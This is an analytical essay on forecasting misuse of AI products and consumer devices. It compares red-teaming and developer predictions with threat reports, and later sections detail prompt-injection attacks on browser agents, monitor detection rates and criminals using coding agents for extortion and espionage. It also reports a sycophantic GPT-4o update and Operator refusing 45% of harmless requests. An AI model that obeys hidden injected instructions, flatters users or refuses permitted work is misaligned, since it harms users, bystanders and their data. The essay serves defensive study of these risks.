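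The published studies that allowed a calculation were all on biological threats. In them, the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it ranged from 0.94 to 2.5. The lowest ratio came from an experiment with 15 teams, in which those with AI did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. The highest came from Anthropic's 2025 test of Claude Opus 4. More powerful models have since come out, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

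Such studies are rare partly because of their cost, which includes software, security and payments to participants, according to OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI*. Researchers also can't ethically ask volunteers to commit the real crime, and performance on a harmless substitute may not predict performance on the real task. In a simpler comparison, OpenAI's testers put questions about weapons to both GPT-4 and ordinary search tools, and found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research.

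### GPT-4's predicted misuses and OpenAI's threat reports

A system card is a developer's report on the tests, risks and safeguards of an AI system, usually published at release. GPT-4's card listed 12 areas of risk. Some of these, such as false statements and effects on jobs, are not misuse. The areas that concern misuse can be compared with OpenAI's later reports on accounts it banned.

The first report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, came out in February 2024. A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) covered an apparent surveillance operation, anti-American articles in Spanish, and, in the case study *Cyber threat actors* (2025), accounts possibly linked to North Korean hackers. OpenAI then published two editions of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. The June 2025 edition described ten cases, and the October 2025 edition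 included a scam network apparently based in Cambodia. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described seven more operations.

| Misuse | OpenAI's assessment in March 2023 | Later threat reports |
|---|---|---|
| Influence campaigns | GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor | Repeated campaigns, including some linked to China and Russia |
| Phishing | Good at drafting realistic messages, given background on the target | Chinese-language accounts sought help with phishing |
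| Hacking | Could explain some software flaws, but was poor at exploiting them | State-linked hackers' use in 2024 fitted this assessment |
| Identifying people | Possible with outside data | An apparent surveillance operation, and requests for information about Americans |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Could shorten research, but was not enough on its own | None of the seven operations in the February 2026 report |
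| Romance and investment scams | No separate entry | Several scam networks |

OpenAI correctly predicted most of the kinds of misuse in the February 2026 report. Of the seven operations, four were influence campaigns and one resembled the targeted deception described in the GPT-4 system card. The other two were scams, which the card covered only with a general remark that people could use GPT-4's text to exploit individuals. Recall, the share of operations OpenAI predicted, is 71% (5/7) if only specific warnings count and 100% if the general remark counts too.

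Testing only for harmful output can also miss routine help that scammers use. One scam network posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Its workers asked ChatGPT for emotionally manipulative messages, but also for translations between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, help with accounts and tax advice. In another scam, criminals posed as lawyers and used ChatGPT mostly for translation. A red team that asks for a translation and gets an accurate one will probably not record a failure, even though a criminal business may need such translations.

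The scale of misuse is much harder to judge than the kind. OpenAI estimated that the dating scam was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it relied mainly on what the scammers had typed, which it could not verify. Some AI-written posts from the influence campaigns got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. The posting account's popularity seems to have affected views more than the use of AI did.

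In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later requests suggested that the campaign went ahead without its help, so the refusal may have done little to reduce the total harm.

This comparison probably makes OpenAI's predictions look more accurate than they were, because the company also searched for the misuse and chose which cases to publish. Its investigators may be more likely to notice the kinds of misuse they expect, and they can't see what happens on other companies' models. The absence of weapons cases from one report doesn't show that nobody tried. The later reports cover newer models than GPT-4, so they are a better test of OpenAI's general expectations about misuse than of its measurements of one model.

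### Why harms get past the testers

Sometimes nobody tests for the harm. Anthropic's exercise, for example, included no attacks on code. Facebook's glasses may be another example, since the company did not show regulators that it had tested the recording light comprehensively in the field. OpenAI acknowledged that it had built and tested GPT-4's safeguards mostly in English and had not thoroughly checked them in other languages. The remedy is to widen the test, which usually means recruiting different people.

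Testers sometimes find a weakness but judge it minor, as researchers did with the flaw that let a former partner open August's smart lock. The researchers needed someone who knew how often people share a home with an abuser, because more testing of the lock would not have corrected their judgement.

A company can also hear about a problem and release the product anyway. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that flattered users, reinforced their anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. This was a malfunction rather than misuse, because no malicious user was involved, but the case is still useful because OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the release decision in unusual detail.

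Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. OpenAI relied on those results and finished the release on 25 April. By 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Besides overruling its testers, OpenAI made the mistake of not testing specifically for sycophancy before release, although it had mentioned the tendency in a footnote to GPT-4's system card 25 months earlier. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour stop a release even when the numbers looked good. That promise is useful only if someone has the authority to delay a launch to enforce it.

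Outsiders can rarely tell why a harm is missing from a system card. Nobody may have looked for it, or a tester may have reported it and a manager dismissed it. Companies publish short summaries of their red-teaming, and confidentiality agreements may prevent employees from saying more.

### Is red-teaming a forecast at all?

Defenders of red-teaming can fairly argue that it is meant to find flaws a developer can fix, not to predict how often people will exploit them. OpenAI stated in GPT-4's system card that its weapons testers were not trying to assess how likely anyone was to use the model for weapons. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes red-teaming, which identifies failures, from field testing, which shows to what extent those failures occur in regular use.

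A red team succeeds if it finds a serious flaw and the developer fixes it. For example, an early version of GPT-4 suggested places to buy unlicensed guns, but the released version refused the same request. If nobody later uses GPT-4 to find such sellers, anyone scoring the testers' warning should record it as unresolved, not as a false alarm.

The defence is less convincing when companies use red-teaming to reassure the public. Gillespie and colleagues note that developers often promote new products as having been red-teamed. A customer who hears that 100 experts tested a product will probably take this as a prediction that it is safe enough to use. The developer needs a prediction too, even if making one was never the red team's job. If testers find 50 flaws and there is time to fix only 10, someone has to estimate which flaws people will exploit most and how much harm will result.

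### Testing a physical device

Tracking tags and camera glasses need different tests from chatbots, because the harm depends heavily on who is near the device and what happens to it after the sale. Majumdar and colleagues criticise developers for testing mainly finished AI models. They propose red-teaming a system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and asking at the start how someone might use it to harm other people. Their proposal is for AI systems, but it would also suit consumer devices.

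Test subjects should include bystanders. A maker could recruit people who agree that someone may film or track them at an unannounced time during the next month, then record how many noticed the light or alert, how long they took and whether they understood it. Testing in sunlight, crowds and noisy streets would matter more than testing in a quiet office.

A tester imitating an abusive partner would need a partner's access to the shared home, the family account, and perhaps the victim's phone and password. Domestic abuse specialists could write the scenarios and actors could play them, so that no victim had to relive the abuse. Testers should check whether a safeguard could put the victim in more danger, for example by alerting the abuser that she has found the device.

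Some problems appear only after months of use. People stop paying attention to frequent alerts, and couples who set up a device together may separate. But even a long trial will miss rare misuse if it is small. Suppose a device will lead to serious misuse in 1 of every 1,000 households. The chance that a trial with 50 households includes even one such case is

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$$

or about 5%, although a million sales would lead to around 1,000 cases. A maker therefore needs actors to stage the rare abuse as well as ordinary households to show how habits change.

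Resale is another risk because a previous owner may keep access to a camera or lock through an old account. Testers should buy, reset and resell the device as customers do, then check whether the new owner can see and remove everyone who still has access. To test for modification, the maker needs people with the tools and time to try to defeat the safeguards, and should repeat the test after major updates. Accessories sold for earlier products are a good starting point because they show which safeguards customers have already paid to remove.

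The maker has to do much of its red-teaming before it finalizes the hardware design. It could then sell a few thousand devices and see how people use them before a wider release, much as OpenAI tries updates on a small group of users. Even if the buyers agreed to take part in such a trial, most of the people they film would have no chance to consent.

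## Do structured foresight methods predict misuse better?

Red-teaming usually needs a working system to attack, and by the time one exists, the maker has often settled the design. Foresight methods, structured procedures for imagining or ranking future harms, can start while a product is only an idea. But people have rarely compared what these methods predicted with the misuse that followed.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Checked against later events? |
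|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel | Answers that experts revise over several rounds | A typical answer and a range | On other subjects; no known check for device misuse |
| Scenario writing | Trends and guesses about how people will respond | Stories about the future | Sometimes, mainly for AI progress |
| Crime-risk scoring | Judges' ratings of a product's features | A score for each product | No known check of the European scores for electronics |
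| Comparison with past products | Records of similar products | A base rate or a list of likely harms | Rarely |
| Probability forecasting | Precise questions with deadlines | Probabilities | Yes, routinely |
| Language-model tools | A description of a product | A list of possible harms | No known check |

### Expert panels and scenarios

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get a group's opinion without a meeting in which the most senior person dominates. An organiser sends the same questions to each expert, who answers anonymously and gives reasons. The organiser then circulates a summary, the experts revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing much.

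Suppose five experts estimate how many police reports will mention a new device in its first year. They answer 10, 50, 100, 400 and 5,000, a median of 100. One of them, who works at a women's refuge, then explains that abusive partners already use a similar device. When all five answer again, they say 80, 150, 200, 400 and 1,000. The median has doubled and the range is much narrower, but the experts may have changed their answers because the argument was good or because they disliked standing out. Nobody can check whether the second median was more accurate until the police figures are available a year later.

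In experiments on questions with known answers, Delphi has generally been more accurate than ordinary group discussion. But its extra rounds can't improve forecasts of a misuse the panel was never asked about. A panel working from the UCL workshop's list of AI crimes, for example, would have had no category for sexual deepfakes.

Scenario writing is better suited to finding harms that nobody has listed. A writer who tells the story of a couple with a smart lock has to decide what happens to the lock when they separate, the question the MIT researchers dismissed. But detailed scenarios, like the stories in the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, rarely come true as written.

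Some writers of AI scenarios have gone back to check them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, published an essay in 2021 called "What 2026 Looks Like" and has since reviewed it (Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). *AI 2027* is easier to score because it gives dates and figures. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, and he links to an update from its authors. At that pace, something the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take about 13 to 17 months. That is good timing for such an ambitious scenario, but it mainly concerns how fast AI advances and is little evidence of whether scenario writers can predict how people will misuse a consumer device.

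### The crime harvest and Project MARC

The British criminologist Ken Pease used the term "crime harvest" for a pattern in which a company designs a product without thinking about crime, the product sells, offenders exploit it, and someone adds security late. Cars are the usual example. Thieves stole them in large numbers for decades before the European Union required electronic immobilisers in new cars from 1998. Grok's image editor went through the same stages in a few weeks. The AirTag fits the pattern less well because Apple included some protection from the start and improved it after people had been stalked with AirTags.

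Crime-risk scoring, which began with theft, is meant to identify a product's need for security before it is sold. A report from the British Home Office's PRC Unit found that thieves concentrate on relatively few products, which share several attributes. In 1999 the criminologist Ron Clarke summarized them as CRAVED: concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable, meaning easy to sell on. A laptop has all six. A freezer is common and fairly valuable, but it is hard to carry away and conceal.

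Project MARC, which the European Commission funded between 2004 and 2006, tried to turn this idea into a test for new electronics. Armitage, Clarke and colleagues (2006), in *Definition of Final Crime Risk Assessment Mechanism*, set out how the team developed it:

1. The team drafted one checklist for a product's vulnerability to theft, based on CRAVED, and another for its security.
2. Experts commented on the drafts, and the team revised them.
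3. Judges rated 15 products on both: three each of music players, handheld organisers, digital cameras, mobile phones and laptops. The judges came from insurers, consumer organisations, law enforcement and manufacturers.
4. The judges explained their ratings. The team used these explanations to build new checklists, giving more weight to factors that came up more often.

If a product scored high on vulnerability and low on security, a government could consider pressuring its maker. But the weights in the new checklists reflect how often experts mentioned a factor, which may differ from how much thieves care about it.

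Vulnerability scores varied disappointingly little between products in Ekblom and Sidebottom's *What Do You Mean, ‘Is It Secure?’* (2007). For example, a Fujifilm camera scored 63, an Apple iPod 59 and a much less famous iAudio music player 55. This may be because burglars often grab a whole handbag with whatever electronics are inside. If so, the products may really have had similar risks, and a checklist would be of little use for choosing between them.

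The evidence on how far the 21 judges agreed is indirect. Individual judges tended to rate a product they considered vulnerable as insecure too, although the two scores were supposed to be independent. When the team combined everyone's scores, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. An invented example with two judges shows how this can happen:

| Product | Judge A: vulnerability, security | Judge B: vulnerability, security | Average |
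|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 8, 2 | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |
| Camera | 2, 8 | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

Each judge considers one product risky and the other safe, but the judges disagree about which is which, so the averages show no difference. Ekblom and Sidebottom suggest that the real judges also had little common basis for their ratings. This is plausible but not certain, because with averages for only 15 products, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.5 to be statistically significant.

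The wording of the checklists probably contributed to the disagreement. "Concealable" could mean that a thief can slip the product into a pocket or that its owner can hide it from thieves. A judge who praised a product's "good brand name" might have meant that it was expensive, enjoyable or easy to sell. Many respondents also said that to complete the security checklist they would need detailed product information, which a maker has before launch but an outside assessor often doesn't.

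Armitage and colleagues concluded that the vulnerability checklist was good enough for provisional use. They rejected the security checklist because it would lead to "limited and unimaginative security", and recommended that experts assess each product individually. Ekblom and Sidebottom, however, thought the project's inconsistent use of words such as "risk" and "vulnerability" might make its plan unworkable.

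*Predicting and Preventing The Theft Of Electronic Products* (Armitage and Pease, 2007) presents the project as a way to assess theft risk, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of the 15 scores with later thefts. That comparison would need the number of each model in use as well as the number stolen.

Even a validated theft score would not predict stalking or covert filming, because it rates the product only as a target for theft. An AirTag would probably score low because it is hardly worth stealing. A misuse checklist would have to cover how easily someone can hide the device near another person, whether it works from a distance, and whether the victim can find out who owns it. A maker could answer these questions before launch, but would face the same problem of getting judges to agree on what the words mean.

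### Comparison with similar products

A forecaster can start from the misuse of earlier products instead of a checklist. Records of misuse and a rough estimate of how many people owned each product give a base rate, which the forecaster adjusts for differences in price, design or safeguards.

Choosing which earlier products to compare a new device with is the difficult part. In September 2021, a forecaster could have compared Ray-Ban Stories with Google Glass, which suggested little misuse, or with camera phones, which suggested thousands of police cases a year in one country. Glass was the better guide to the first 18 months, but camera phones became more useful once sales grew.

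Some evidence suggests that structured comparison with past cases improves forecasts. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong asked experts to predict how real conflicts had ended, and those who listed and rated similar past cases did better than those who relied on unaided judgement. But conflicts are very different from consumer devices, and a similar experiment with past launches would be needed to show whether the method works for misuse.

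### Tools that suggest harms

Several research groups have built tools that use language models to suggest what might go wrong with an AI product. These cost little to run and can produce hundreds of ideas in minutes. The groups mostly evaluated the tools by whether people found the ideas useful.

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that generates examples of possible harms from a description of an AI system and its setting. The tool combines the people affected with common ways that AI goes wrong, writes short stories about these combinations, and asks a language model or paid participants to complete the stories with harms. The researchers examined 4,113 harms from five scenarios and interviewed nine professionals, who found harms they thought they would have missed, though some worried about having to review so many. The researchers did not test whether any of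 the harms later occurred.

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for people writing instructions for a language model. Next to the user's text, it shows news about related incidents, along with possible uses, people affected and harms. In an early study at Google, none of the six participants without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms at this stage, so a reminder could well be useful. In a later test with 42 people, participants became better at identifying possible harms on their own after using the tool. Raters also judged how likely and severe 895 of the harms were. These likelihood ratings are closer to forecasts than a count of ideas is, but they remain opinions until someone compares them with what happens.

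RiskRAG retrieves risks from other developers' documents and the AI Incident Database (Rao et al.). Its user studies tested whether its reports helped people choose an AI model more carefully. Developers rarely mention malicious use, so a tool that draws on their documents may also underreport it unless it gives enough weight to the incidents.

*RiskLens* (2026) comes closest to a structured comparison with past cases. The researchers collected 2,034 incidents and 10,443 AI products. Their tool describes a new product by features such as its technology, setting and users, then ranks the incidents that seem most relevant. For an email marketing service, for example, it selected a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write phishing emails that could get past spam filters. A simpler method that compared only the wording of descriptions selected a case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a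 dangerous challenge.

The language model GPT-4o judged the past incident chosen by the tool more relevant than the one chosen by the simpler method in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86%. This result doesn't measure how accurately the tool predicts misuse, and GPT-4o had also supplied the ratings used to train the tool. In a check of 50 comparisons, human judgments matched GPT-4o's 86% of the time, so its preferences weren't arbitrary. In the user study, 21 people rated their own risk plans more highly after using the tool, but there was no control group, and some of them might have improved their plans just by thinking for longer.

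The researchers also tested the tool on 150 products from a later period, November 2024 to June 2026, and it won 85% of the comparisons. Again, GPT-4o judged relevance and nobody checked whether the products caused harm. To test the tool's predictions with the same data, researchers could take products from before November 2024, record which harms the tool suggests for each, and count how many appear among the 1,688 incidents added later. They could then calculate recall and precision for the products involved.

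*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) notes that researchers had also done little empirical evaluation of the broader questionnaires and scorecards that organisations use to consider an AI system's effects. In that study, teams tried three of these on imaginary video chatbots and found them potentially helpful for imagining harms. Because the chatbots did not exist, the study could not test whether the tools helped teams predict actual misuse.

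The output format also limits what a tool can predict. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) includes the instructions for one brainstorming tool, which require the model to give a specific risk in under ten words. "Malicious Uses" is one of the categories it can choose. Fewer than ten words can name a kind of harm, but leave little room to say who will do it to whom, and none to say how often or when.

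### Probability forecasts

Forecasters who give probabilities have the best-tested record, because contests regularly score them with measures such as the Brier score. Until recently, a good forecast could take a team of superforecasters (people with unusually strong records at predicting world events) weeks and cost thousands of dollars, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

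AI has largely removed that barrier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes AI systems that now match superforecasters on a standard test. In a summer 2026 contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of the ten best AI bots finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, also found that a team of all 274 bots did much worse, finishing 12 points behind the professionals. A maker that asks a large panel about misuse should therefore care more about the panelists' skill than about their number.

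It is unknown whether this skill carries over to misuse. Useful forecasts about safeguards are often conditional on whether the maker adds one, and Alexander writes that researchers still need to learn how well AI forecasters handle conditional questions. Someone also has to think of a harm before anyone can forecast it. A language-model tool could propose a wide range of harms, and people or systems with a forecasting track record could then estimate their probabilities and rank them.

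### How accurate are forecasts of technology?

Forecasts of test scores and revenue are easier to check than forecasts of misuse, so they provide better evidence of how well people forecast a new technology. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
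| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | 2026 |

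Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, expecting it in 6 to 18 months would have worked well.

These errors are less independent than the length of the table suggests. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says many of his early forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new. One wrong assumption like this can make a whole set of forecasts wrong. Todd also judged his own predictions, though harshly.

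Forecasters scored better in other evaluations. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, at 40% against an actual 40.7%. Forecasts for a test of computer use were a little low, at 60% against 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. Cybench is the most relevant of these tests to misuse, but a single test can't show that people generally underestimate dangerous abilities.

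The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025. It counted 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly correct ones. These rates are hard to interpret without a probability for each prediction, because being right half the time would be excellent if the predictions were long shots but poor if they were near certainties.

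### From slow forecasts to late safeguards

An error about how capable or popular a product will be usually becomes an error about misuse. Roughly,

$$\text{cases per year} = \text{users} \times \text{share who misuse it} \times \text{cases per offender}$$

Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts 300 cases of misuse a year for every million users, but expects one million users when there will be six million. The forecast is 300 cases a year and the outcome is 1,800, only because the forecaster underestimated the number of users.

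Growth turns the same kind of mistake into an error about timing. If cases start at $m_0$ a year and multiply by $g$ every year, they reach a level $M$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln(M/m_0)}{\ln g}$$

years. With 100 cases at first and 1,600 as the level that counts as misuse at scale, annual doubling gives a lead time of four years. If cases quadruple every year instead, it is two. A regulator who plans a rule for the third year would expect to be a year early and would actually be a year late.

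Todd made a related mistake with test scores. He had not fully appreciated that, when progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as from 10% to 20%. Someone watching misuse grow from 20 cases to 40 could easily dismiss the increase for the same reason.

Better capability can also let a larger share of people misuse a product, as happened with the text generators that followed GPT-2. If unskilled people can misuse a product two years earlier than forecasters expected, the safeguards planned for them may not exist yet.

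AI forecasters underestimated how fast the technology would improve, but that does not justify raising every misuse forecast. Most of them rightly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. The warnings about Google Glass and about deepfakes in the 2024 elections predicted too much misuse too soon.

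## How do forecasts for AI agents compare with the record so far?

An AI agent uses software, accounts or devices to carry out tasks in several steps. A chatbot can draft a complaint to a landlord, but an agent can also find the address, send the complaint and cancel the rent payment. Offenders can therefore use an agent to do work as well as to get advice. Outsiders also have a reason to attack the agent, because it can access its owner's email, files and money.

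OpenAI and Anthropic have published launch forecasts for their agents with far more numbers than Apple gave for the AirTag or Facebook gave for its camera glasses. Most of these forecasts cover agents that use a web browser for ordinary customers, but the best-documented misuse involves agents that write and run code.

### Three routes to harm

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could order groceries or book tickets in a browser. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts the main risks by whether the user, the website or the AI model is "misaligned", meaning it works against what people want.

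An email account shows how these risks differ. A man might tell an agent to search his former partner's inbox for her new address. A stranger might send her an email with hidden text instructing any agent that reads it to forward her private messages. Instructions that a third party hides in material an agent reads are called a prompt injection. Or her own agent might unintentionally delete the wrong messages while tidying the inbox.

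The man's search and the stranger's email are misuse, but the deletion is a malfunction, so it should not count for or against a forecast of misuse.

Prompt injection also differs from misuse of an AirTag or camera glasses, where the offender is the person using the device. The victim of a prompt injection is normally the user, and the offender may never have touched the product. Bystanders can be harmed too, since a stolen inbox contains other people's emails.

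The cause of an incident can be hard to identify afterwards. If an agent leaks a file, investigators need to know what the user asked for, which pages the agent read and how it reasoned. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that public reports leave out useful but sensitive records such as an agent's browser history. Incident databases may also use different categories. In OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), the monitor's explanation describes a flaw as a malfunction, even though hidden instructions could exploit it. Anyone counting misuse would have to reclassify a real attack that used the flaw.

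### What the developers predicted

In its forecast for Operator, OpenAI named all three kinds of risk and included a test of each. The agent refused 97% of harmful tasks such as buying illegal goods. But on a standard test it also wrongly refused 45% of harmless requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. In 100 typical tasks without safeguards, Operator made 13 errors. Five were hard to undo or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a wrongly dated reminder to take medication.

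In March 2025 OpenAI offered the model behind Operator to outside developers and added a warning to the system card that they could use it for "automated spam or fraud at greater volume". The warning is one of the card's few statements about how much misuse might occur, but it gives no figure.

ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025, combining Operator's browser with research tools and the ability to run code. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), human testers concentrated on biological weapons and prompt injection. In separate tests, the agent refused 98.5% of tasks that invaded someone's privacy. It refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, less often than a recent version of Operator had (89% compared with 98%).

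OpenAI's chief executive warned publicly that ChatGPT Agent might disclose private data. OECD's *OpenAI CEO Warns of ChatGPT Agent Data Disclosure Risks* (2025) records this as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had yet reported any harm. The warning is an unusually clear example of a launch forecast because it has a date, names a product and came before any known cases.

Anthropic began testing its browser agent with 1,000 paying customers in August 2025. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* warned that prompt injections could cause agents to delete files, steal data or make financial transactions. In one test, an email posing as a security notice caused the agent to delete the user's messages. Anthropic blocked financial and some other high-risk websites, and advised customers not to use the agent for sensitive legal or medical matters. It also acknowledged that internal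 tests could not reproduce how people browse in real life.

Outside critics thought these precautions were not enough. Anthropic's safeguards had reduced the share of successful attacks to 11.2%, which Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, called "a catastrophic failure rate". He doubted that releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. Anthropic had improved the protection but not perfected it when it offered the agent to all its paying customers in 2026.

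### How often do hidden instructions work?

Developers measure protection against prompt injection by planting attacks and counting how many succeed. The table shows the results where a developer published figures both with and without safeguards.

| Agent | Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 31 scenarios | 62% | 23% |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 123 cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
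| Claude in Chrome with the model Opus 4.5 | Harder test, 2026 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude in Chrome with the model Opus 5 | Harder test, 2026 | 3.8% | 0% |

The two rows for 2026 come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. They suggest that most of the improvement came from a better model and newer safeguards, since the best safeguards of November 2025 barely helped the older model. With the newer safeguards, attacks also failed against two other recent models, but 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged them all low in severity.

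Rates from different tests aren't comparable. OpenAI chose the 31 test scenarios for Operator because they had worked against earlier versions of the model, so the 62% success rate doesn't estimate how often a typical attack would work. A manual review found that only one of the scenarios that still worked was truly concerning, and a separate monitor caught it.

Measured attack success depends heavily on the choice of test, even within one company. Without extra safeguards, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 model on the company's original test, but 3.8% succeeded on a harder one, which used stronger attacks from professional testers. Anthropic retired the original test because it could no longer reveal any weakness. On another internal test, Anthropic put the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 below 0.08%.

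The attacker's goal matters too. ChatGPT agent ignored 99.5% of irrelevant or malicious instructions in artificially generated web pages, but it resisted only 67% of attacks that told it to fetch private data, compared with 75% for the recent version of Operator. These last two figures are for the model alone, without the monitors and confirmation requests that also protected customers.

Instructions hidden in emails, web pages or files remained harder to stop than a user's open attempts to override the rules. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of open attempts succeeded against one version of GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's tests in August 2026. Hidden instructions succeeded 3.77% of the time against that version and about 3% against two others.

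### From test results to real attacks

A success rate shows how often an attack works once an agent meets it, but not how often agents meet attacks. The number of successful attacks is roughly

$$\text{successful attacks} = \text{pages read} \times \text{share containing an attack} \times \text{success rate}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people each use an agent that reads 1,000 pages a month for them, and that one page in a million contains an attack. The agents would encounter 1,000 attacks a month, of which 112 would succeed at a success rate of 11.2%, or 3 at a rate of 0.3%.

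Now suppose that agents become popular and criminals plant attacks on one page in 10,000. The agents then meet 100,000 attacks a month, and 300 succeed even at the lower rate. The better-protected agent would cause more harm in total. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this kind of change, saying that as an agent like the one in its Atlas browser becomes more helpful, it also becomes a "higher-value target".

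Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a chance of

$$1 - 0.997^{1000} \approx 0.95$$

of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent that ignores a trick once will probably ignore it again, and a developer may notice the attempts and block them. The calculation still shows why a rate below 1% may not be reassuring. Some tests allow for persistence. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment, and the attacker adapted its methods as it went.

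Even a rate of zero doesn't rule out rare successes. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Tests also don't cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. During one session, Operator's testers found new attacks that lowered its monitor's detection rate to 79%. OpenAI updated the monitor and raised the detection rate to 99% within a day, but a criminal who had found those attacks first would have faced the weaker monitor.

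The user's own request can make an attack more likely to work. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT to OpenAI, which says it worked in half of the tests where the user asked the agent to research the day's emails thoroughly. Someone who asked for a short summary of one message might have been in much less danger.

When attacks are rare, most warnings can also be false alarms, and users may start to dismiss them all. Operator's monitor caught 99% of test attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or 0.34%. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, then over a million screens the monitor would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and stop the agent about 3,400 times on harmless screens. Only about 3% of its warnings would be correct, compared with 90% in OpenAI's test.

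Real attacks exist. Anthropic says it trains its models partly on attacks it has found by monitoring real use, but it did not say how many in its announcement. In 2025, researchers at the security company Radware showed that hidden text in an email could make ChatGPT's research agent hand over data from a Gmail account without the user clicking anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw, and according to the OECD entry, nobody had confirmed an attack that used it.

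People who run an agent themselves may have less protection than customers of a large developer. OpenClaw, for example, is a free personal agent that users install on their own computers or servers. In September 2026 Anthropic listed prompt injection against OpenClaw installations among the methods of opportunistic criminals, but it did not estimate how many of these attacks succeeded. That number may be particularly hard to establish because no single company sees what happens on every installation.

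### Criminals who use coding agents

The record of people directing agents to do harm is much fuller. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The agent helped break into networks, chose which data to steal and studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, which was sometimes more than $500,000.

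The same report described North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep technology jobs at large American companies under false identities. The scheme predates language models, so not all of the harm is new, but AI seems to have removed a bottleneck because the workers no longer needed years of training in programming and English.

Anthropic expected attacks like the extortion campaign to become more common. This forecast was useful, but Anthropic made it after the first case, not at launch. Three months later, the company announced that it had stopped an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that Claude Code had carried out 80% to 90% of the work.

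Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that 80% had misused Claude Code. They scored each account from 0 to 100 based on the threat the offender posed, the model's contribution and the possible damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six months.

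That increase may mean that offenders became more dangerous, but Anthropic may also have become better at finding the dangerous ones, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. They selected accounts they had enough detail about, which probably favours long and serious operations. The scores measure how concerning an account was, not whether its attacks worked.

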